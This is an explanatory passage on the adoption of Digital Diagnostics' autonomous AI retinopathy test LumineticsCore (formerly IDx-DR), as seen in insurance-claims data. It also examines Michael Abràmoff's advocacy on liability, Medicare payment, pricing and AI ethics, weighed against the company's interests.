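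The menu also had no test for the other diseases IDx named in 2018. According to OraSure's biography of Bertrand, he expanded Digital Diagnostics "across multiple core disease areas", but judging by the products on sale, it is still mainly a company with one diagnostic test.

### IDx-DR becomes LumineticsCore

Digital Diagnostics renamed IDx-DR as LumineticsCore on 28 March 2023 (Digital Diagnostics, 2023). "Luminetics" combines "illuminate" with "cybernetics", the study of communication and automatic control in machines and living things. "Core" marked the product as the first in a planned line. Jacque Engle, the company's vice president of marketing, said that people often mixed up the letters in IDx-DR and that the old name had a "clinical, robotic feel". The company wanted a name that patients and doctors would find approachable.

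The product's technology and FDA-authorised use stayed the same under the new name, so the 2017 trial of IDx-DR was still the main evidence for it.

The product's change of name complicated the company's records. Announcements on its website from August 2020, January 2022 and August 2022 now call the product LumineticsCore, although they predate that name by months or years, so someone evidently edited them later. Digital Diagnostics (2022) also sent a version of the co-founder announcement to PR Newswire on 13 January 2022, and a surviving copy uses the name IDx-DR throughout. Such copies are a better source for quoting the company's older statements, since the website does not always preserve the original wording.

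### Announced partnerships

In August 2020 the company claimed a presence in 17 markets, but it used the word "presence" loosely. It reported that an entire province in Poland was using the software to test residents with diabetes, and that several outpatient clinics in Vienna and several practices in the Netherlands had it. In Germany the company had completed a pilot and was still negotiating with insurers. It described Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates only as emerging markets and named no clinics there. The list shows where the company was trying to do business, but not how many people in those countries took the test.

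IDx's growth in the United States depended partly on a Topcon camera, the NW400, because the FDA had authorised IDx-DR for use only with that model. Clinics with a different camera had to buy an NW400 first.

Some customers were also investors. OSF HealthCare, a Catholic hospital group, uses LumineticsCore, and its venture arm invested in the 2022 round. The University of Iowa, also a part-owner, ran the first American hospital system to adopt the product. These arrangements fit Abràmoff's strategy of finding investors with useful connections. However, a purchase by a part-owner is weaker evidence of demand than one by a health system with no stake.

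Other sites had no such tie in the public record. Labcorp, a chain of medical laboratories, installed LumineticsCore in nine of its patient service centres in Alabama, according to Medical Device Network. Many people with diabetes already visit laboratories for blood tests, so an eye test there could save them another trip. In 2025 Digital Diagnostics publicised the product's use at Banner Health, SSM Health and a clinic in Utah. In January 2026 it published a summary of a webinar about how SSM and the hospital company HCA were using autonomous AI in primary care.

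The company's totals are larger. Digital Diagnostics claims more than 70 health systems as customers in *OSF Healthcare's Journey with LumineticsCore*, and *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 paper, repeats the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics. Neither total shows how often each site uses the test.

In February 2023 the company had about 100 employees, most of them working remotely, and offices in Coralville, Chicago and Austin. Abràmoff stressed the importance of its "customer success" team, which helps clinics make the product work after they buy it.

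### What the insurance claims show

American clinics bill insurers by entering a numbered code for each service. Since January 2021 one code, 92229, has covered retinal examinations by autonomous AI. Researchers can count how often it appears in large sets of bills without relying on the manufacturers. But the code does not identify the product, so the counts include EyeArt and AEYE-DS as well as LumineticsCore. They leave out examinations that a clinic never billed or billed under another code.

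*Characterizing the clinical adoption of medical AI through U.S. insurance claims* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found 15,097 claims for AI retinopathy examinations between January 2021 and June 2023, in a database estimated to hold about 40 per cent of all American claims. If the database captured the same share of these examinations, the national total would be about 38,000 in 29 months, fewer than the 45,000 people a year whom Abràmoff said IDx-DR was already testing in Europe in 2017.

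The estimate of 38,000 is rough because the database mainly covers private insurance plans and so under-represents people over 65, many of whom have diabetes. But even a much larger total would have produced modest income. At Medicare's 2021 rate of $45.36, 38,000 examinations would have brought clinics about $1.7 million, before they paid any manufacturer for its software. Private insurers may have paid more. In the same period, Digital Diagnostics raised $75 million, so its investors were paying for future growth.

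Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counts the Medicare patients who received any AI service with its own billing code. The annual number rose from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, but most of that growth came from fields other than eye care. An AI service for reading heart traces ranked second, with almost 40,000 patients over the whole period. Retinopathy ranked below it, so fewer than 40,000 Medicare patients had an AI eye examination in the first three years of its billing code.

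Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, described an analysis of the records of almost five million people with diabetes at 62 American health care organisations. Only 3,440 of these patients had an AI eye examination from 2021 to 2023, a share the researchers put at 0.09 per cent. On average, each organisation tested about 55 people over the three years.

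KFF Health News described a group of clinics that did far more, carrying out about 700 AI eye examinations in one year, nearly a quarter of which found retinopathy. The low average probably means that most of the 62 organisations used the technology rarely or not at all. The concentration of patients in one region also suggests this, since more than 80 per cent of those who had AI examinations lived in the South, compared with 40 per cent of those who had other kinds of eye imaging. Almost half of the patients who had AI examinations were Black, a group that the company had said it wanted to serve, compared with about a quarter for other imaging.

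Wu and colleagues described the rise in claims as exponential, but the analysis Hutton reported found that examinations barely changed, from 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 to 58.6 in 2023. Wu and colleagues counted from the month the code took effect, so even modest use would look like rapid growth. Use may also have spread mainly among clinics outside the 62 organisations.

The flat rate is still a bad sign, because the same organisations nearly tripled their use of remote imaging read by people. They evidently wanted to examine more eyes without an appointment at a specialist's office, but they mostly chose human readers. Hutton listed obstacles including cost, limited awareness, the work of fitting the software into a clinic's routine and the need for FDA approval of each combination of software and camera.

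There is much less evidence for 2025 and 2026. Serif Health, which sells data on insurance prices, reported in March 2026 that 92229 was arguably the most widely adopted AI code in insurers' contracts. That is good for the manufacturers, since clinics are more likely to offer a test that insurers have agreed to pay for. But a contract only sets a price, and a clinic can have a contract without ever performing the examination.

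The newest independent counts of examinations stop at the end of 2023, before most of the partnerships the company publicised in 2025. Nagy, Westlund and colleagues (2025) have planned a study that would extend the record to December 2024. It will compare AI with remote human reading and ordinary eye appointments among adults with type 2 diabetes, and measure how many patients had each kind of examination.

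## How the company shaped Abràmoff's policy advocacy

AI eye examinations spread slowly, partly because clinics needed to know who would be liable for a wrong diagnosis and how insurers would pay for the test. American rules on both were written for diagnoses made by doctors. From 2017, Abràmoff raised these problems with Congress, regulators and medical associations, often proposing solutions that IDx had already adopted.

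Abràmoff's testimony, his papers and the official decisions show what he argued and when. They are weaker evidence of how many people he persuaded, because most accounts of his influence come from him or his company.

### Who answers for a wrong diagnosis

When a specialist misreads a retinal photograph, the patient can sue the specialist, but IDx-DR was used without one. The family doctor who received the result usually could not read the photograph to check it, and IDx knew from its 2017 trial that the software would miss some cases. A doctor who might be held liable for those misses had good reason not to buy the test.

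Abràmoff held that the maker of an autonomous AI should answer for its diagnoses, and IDx carried medical liability insurance for this purpose. He mentioned the insurance at a hearing of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, on 13 November 2018. He later told Innovation Iowa that the remark became "this big thing that went everywhere". By his account, it led to a strong letter of support from the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, and an invitation to brief the Senate Finance Committee.

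Two press reports of the hearing, Healio's *Physician CEO discusses benefits, challenges to AI in medicine at FTC hearing* (2019) and Miliard's *FTC hearing*, covered his remarks on safety and validation but did not mention the insurance. So the evidence that it caused a stir is his own recollection.

The American Medical Association adopted a matching policy at its annual meeting in June 2019. Under *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019), liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know the risks of an AI system and prevent harm. For autonomous AI, that is the developer, which "must accept this liability" for system failure or misdiagnosis through measures such as insurance and customer agreements. The reasoning fits IDx-DR well because the company could test and correct the software, while a family doctor could only decide whether to use it.

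The AMA's policy came seven months after the hearing and closely resembled what IDx was already doing. But doctors had their own reason to want it because, as MedTech Dive reported, the AMA would now press for developers, not physicians, to be held responsible for problems with the technology. The AMA might well have taken that position without Abràmoff. In Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, he said only that the company's work "aligns with" the policy and did not claim to have caused it.

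*Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, a 2020 paper by Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, added to the definition of autonomous AI the condition that the system's creator assumes medical liability. Software would not meet this definition if the company selling it left that liability with the clinic.

It is less clear how much risk the maker takes on. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (Saenz, Harned and colleagues, 2023), which Abràmoff co-wrote, describes two grounds on which someone might sue a developer. They are negligence in designing, testing or introducing the system, and breach of contract if the system does not perform to the agreed specifications. However, a test with 87 per cent sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 cases even when it works as specified, so a patient whose case is missed might have no claim on either ground.

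Developers can also insure themselves, cap their total liability to a hospital and require the hospital to compensate them for harm its staff cause. Accepting liability on these terms costs much less than promising to pay for every missed case.

In the same paper, Saenz and colleagues reassured doctors about liability. Legal scholars had considered eight scenarios in which a physician uses autonomous AI and expected possible liability in two, when the doctor ignores correct advice that matches standard care or follows wrong advice that departs from it. Simulated jurors often excused the doctor who followed wrong advice. Saenz and colleagues concluded that courts should favour doctors who follow a rigorously validated system, but acknowledged that only actual lawsuits would settle the question.

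The AMA's policy does not bind the courts. AJMC (2026) reported that American malpractice law still holds physicians accountable whether or not they use AI, and that no federal statute assigns shared responsibility to an AI system. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that some scholars would extend product liability, the law on defective goods, to AI developers. That would make part of Abràmoff's position law, even for developers who had not accepted it voluntarily.

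The AMA reaffirmed its liability policy in 2025, but a newer policy is less favorable to autonomous AI. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints both. Under the newer policy, a "qualified human" should be able to override an AI's output in medical decisions, with few exceptions. The AMA defines that person as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Few family doctors could diagnose retinopathy from a photograph, so LumineticsCore is acceptable in most of their offices only if it counts as an exception.

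Tyroch's own proposal, submitted in March 2026, would have the AMA draft model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care. It does not mention diagnostic tests.

### Paying for a test that no doctor reads

Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, calculates its fees for outpatient services from the physician's work, the costs of running the practice and malpractice cover. When software makes the diagnosis, there is no physician's work to price, but the clinic still has to pay for the software. In 2017 no billing code described such a test.

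Abràmoff raised the problem in Washington before the FDA had authorised IDx-DR. On 25 October 2017 he joined other founders of university spin-outs at two congressional briefings, one sponsored by the House R&D Caucus and the other by the Senate Competitiveness Caucus, according to the University of Iowa. The Science Coalition, which campaigns for federal research funding, organised the briefings to discuss how such funding helps create companies.

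In the Digital Diagnostics release *IDx founder speaks to Congress about how to spur innovation*, Abràmoff said that payment was "focused on physician effort and not on an AI diagnosis". He told Miller, "We need some reimbursement to make the company grow." These remarks are the clearest evidence that the company's need for reimbursement shaped his policy position on payment.

On 28 May 2019, Abràmoff presented an early version of his payment framework at a congressional briefing in the hearing room of the Senate Finance Committee, which oversees Medicare. That same month, the AMA panel that maintains America's billing codes created 92229, the first code for autonomous AI, which clinics could use from January 2021. The panel hoped the code would improve access by bringing retinal imaging into primary care. The briefing came too late in the process to have had much influence on the code.

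In March 2020, Abràmoff told Delmendo that most health plans had already embraced IDx-DR and that customers were receiving payment (*Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). If so, the code mainly made payment more predictable.

In July 2020 the National Committee for Quality Assurance gave insurers another reason to pay for retinal examinations by autonomous AI. The committee publishes HEDIS, a set of measures that Americans use to judge health plans. One is the share of members with diabetes who have had a retinal examination, with a goal of at least 80 per cent, and the committee clarified that an examination by autonomous AI counts. Insurers and clinics can earn money by meeting these measures, so the test could be worth more to them than its direct effect on medical costs.

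In August 2020, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) proposed paying for the test, according to Digital Diagnostics. In November 2021 it set national values of $45 to $64 per examination, starting in January 2022, nearly four years after the FDA's decision. CMS also confirmed that the test counted towards its quality measure for diabetic eye examinations. Private insurers often set their fees as a multiple of Medicare's, so the new values affected their payments too.

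Digital Diagnostics' *Founder Story* says Abràmoff's work led to the billing code and the HEDIS change. He campaigned for payment and his company stood to gain from both, but the organizations responsible for them made their own decisions. It is hard to say how much he influenced those decisions.

### How he arrived at a price

Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, explained how the company had chosen its price. They considered several other methods and rejected them:

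- Charging what a specialist receives would save insurers nothing.
- Charging only the cost of testing one more patient would never repay the research and trials.
- Charging each clinic up front for the full cost of development would put the software out of reach of all but the richest health systems.

They started instead with what insurers already spend and divided it among all the patients who should have the test. If *v* is the current fee for an eye examination and *c* is the share of patients who have one, the price per patient is *v* × *c*. For Medicare patients, the company used a fee of $175 and a share of 30 per cent, which gives $52.50. The paper rounds this to about $55.

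Among 1,000 patients, for example, 300 have the examination and Medicare spends $52,500. The same money would pay for an AI test for all 1,000 at $52.50 each. At $55 each, the tests would cost $55,000.

The calculation leaves out costs after the first test, which Abràmoff and colleagues stated were outside the framework. If a tenth of those 1,000 patients have retinopathy, the software flags about 177 people, including false alarms. Sending them all to a specialist at $175 each would add about $31,000 and bring the total to around $86,000. That may be worth the money, since early treatment can save a patient's sight, but the promise of testing everyone for the current budget covers only the first test.

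The price also depends heavily on how many patients already have examinations. If 50 per cent do, the same formula gives $87.50. If 15 per cent do, a rate that Abràmoff cited to Delmendo for insured patients aged 10 to 64, it gives about $26.

Medicare's range of $45 to $64 includes the company's $55, but this doesn't show that CMS accepted the company's formula. CMS bases such expenses on suppliers' invoices, so the price alone could have influenced the fee. At the bottom of the range, a clinic that paid the company $55 per test would lose money on each Medicare patient. The framework also allows makers to charge in other ways, such as by volume or by population.

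Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, criticised payment per use in general. They argued from experience with older medical devices that it could lead doctors to overuse AI. Their alternatives included paying for better outcomes, limiting payment for new products to a fixed period and rewarding makers who reduce bias. Abràmoff's framework, published about three weeks later, does not cite their paper.

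Their worry about overuse applies less to a test that most patients need once a year and that many never get. Insurance claims through the end of 2023 suggest that AI eye exams are used too little. But the framework is also presented as a guide to pricing other AI services, and some of those have no natural limit on how often a clinic can bill for them.

### Ethics, trials and bias

In April 2020 IDx announced new ethical guidelines for computers that make clinical diagnoses, most likely those in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*. Abràmoff and colleagues had no earlier product to guide them, so they had used ethical and accountability principles to write rules for evaluating autonomous AI. The paper explains how they applied these rules in the IDx-DR trial, the FDA review and the product's introduction. The guidelines were therefore based on practical experience, but they also described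 a process that IDx had already completed.

At the FTC hearing, Abràmoff argued that new AI products should go through a preregistered trial with locked software, as IDx-DR had. He said the trial should also cover staff training, labelling and the clinic's routine, because a system that works in a laboratory may fail in a busy clinic. When asked about human control, he said trials should show whether the level of control keeps patients at least as safe as before.

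Abràmoff also gave a strategic reason for caution. Miliard reported his warning that if companies neglected safety, people would push back against the technology and medicine would lose its benefits. A scandal over another company's product could also have hurt IDx.

Abràmoff wanted researchers to judge AI by patient outcomes rather than doctors' opinions, since nobody had validated the doctors that way. He told Delmendo that IDx-DR was the only diagnostic technique for diabetic retinopathy validated against clinical outcome in a preregistered trial. This overstates what the 2017 trial did. As he acknowledged in the same answer, it used surrogate markers, which are signs of disease that predict the outcome. It did not follow patients to see who lost their sight.

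Abràmoff pursued these ideas through the Collaborative Community on Ophthalmic Imaging, a group linked to the FDA. He was a founding member and chairs its working group on the principles of AI. The group proposed "metrics for ethics", which measure how well a system meets principles such as fairness. One is population-achieved sensitivity, which combines a test's accuracy with how many people it reaches.

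Suppose 100 people in a town have retinopathy. A specialist who detects 90 per cent of cases but sees only 30 of these people finds 27. Software that detects 87 per cent and reaches 70 of them finds 61. Counting the cases found across the whole town makes sense for public health because an examination can help only the people who have it. This measure also favours access, which is the company's main selling point.

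Abràmoff, Tarver and colleagues, including FDA officials, used this measure in a wider review of bias, *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity* (2023). They followed a device through six phases, from the first idea to monitoring after release, and warned that bias can enter at any phase, even if the makers removed it earlier.

One of their examples was an algorithm meant to identify patients who needed extra help. It predicted the cost of their care instead, so Black patients received similar care to healthier white patients. They also suggested building in assumptions that hold for every race, citing the 2017 trial of IDx-DR.

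They called for trials whose participants resemble the people who will use the device. The 2017 trial only partly met this standard, because its analysis left out a disproportionate number of Black participants.

*Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Abràmoff, presents the views of 14 experts on how established research ethics should apply to such trials. The test case was a trial of autonomous AI for retinopathy in young people. After two surveys and a meeting, the panel recommended checking for bias before deployment, comparing the AI with existing care and considering whether patients can get treatment after a positive result.

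Several panellists in the first survey also raised an objection to the argument from access. They worried about "tiers of care", in which wealthier groups see a specialist in person and poorer groups get only the AI. Others thought the software could be useful without matching an ophthalmologist. A less thorough examination benefits someone who would otherwise have none, but a health system could also use the software as a reason not to provide specialists.

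*The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a commentary on the study, stressed that an accurate model has little value if it does not improve patients' outcomes. This standard is harder for LumineticsCore to meet than that of the 2017 trial, because many patients who test positive miss their eye appointment.

### Allies in Washington

In 2019 Abràmoff founded the AI Healthcare Coalition, which works on health care AI policy. Its executive director in 2022 was Cybil Roehrenbeck, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells and second author on his payment framework.

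On 6 June 2022, three days before the framework appeared, Digital Diagnostics hosted two members of Congress, Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa and Mike Kelly of Pennsylvania. They saw a demonstration of IDx-DR, according to Digital Diagnostics' *Congressional Healthy Futures Task Force, Modernization Subcommittee* (2022). Abràmoff, Roehrenbeck and John Bertrand, then the chief executive, joined them for a discussion. Kelly's support on payment would have been useful because he sat on the health subcommittee of the House Ways and Means Committee, which shares responsibility for Medicare.

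Miller-Meeks also held a bipartisan Capitol Hill briefing on AI in patient care on 25 June 2025 (Office of Congresswoman Mariannette Miller-Meeks, 2025). Digital Diagnostics publicised the briefing on 1 July, which suggests that the company took part.

Abràmoff regards this kind of work as central to what he built. McKeough's profile for the AMA, *Using entrepreneurship, and AI, to expand access to care*, quotes him as saying that creating an "ecosystem" of regulators, doctors and insurers willing to accept autonomous AI was "the biggest challenge and the biggest job".

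### Interest and conviction

All of these positions also helped the company. The billing code and Medicare's decision brought revenue, and the HEDIS change gave insurers a reason to want the test. IDx had already paid for its trial, so strict validation rules would mainly raise costs for companies that had not yet run one. Accepting liability reassured buyers, and the payment framework allows a maker to recover the cost of liability protection through its price.

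Some of the benefits went to competitors, however. Makers of other autonomous retinal tests can use code 92229, and Abràmoff told the FTC that the route IDx had worked out with the FDA was now open to any company. Accepting liability was also risky, since one large judgment could badly damage a company with a single main product.

Abràmoff's research on automated diagnosis and his concern about the shortage of specialists both predate IDx, so he probably did not take up the cause of access to sell a product. This reasoning applies less to his views on billing and liability, which he began to press in Washington when the company needed answers on both. McKeough reports that Abràmoff did not get rich from the company, but this is hard to check while it remains private.

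Abràmoff has generally been open about his stake. He appeared at the FTC as the founder and chief executive of IDx, and Saenz and colleagues listed his company affiliation. The payment framework states in its main text that he is "potentially biased towards monetary reimbursement for AI" and that another author, Juli Goldstein, has a similar conflict. It says the remaining authors have no financial or other interest in payment for AI, although one of them, Roehrenbeck, ran the coalition that Abràmoff had founded.

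Abràmoff raised the issue of payment as IDx prepared to apply to the FDA, and of liability once clinics were using the product. This timing fits the idea that the company's problems prompted his arguments. But a doctor with no shares who wanted the test to reach patients would have faced the same obstacles and might have proposed the same solutions, so timing and shared interest cannot prove his motive. A position that clearly cost the company money would be better evidence of conviction. Accepting liability comes closest, although insurance and contract terms can limit that cost.
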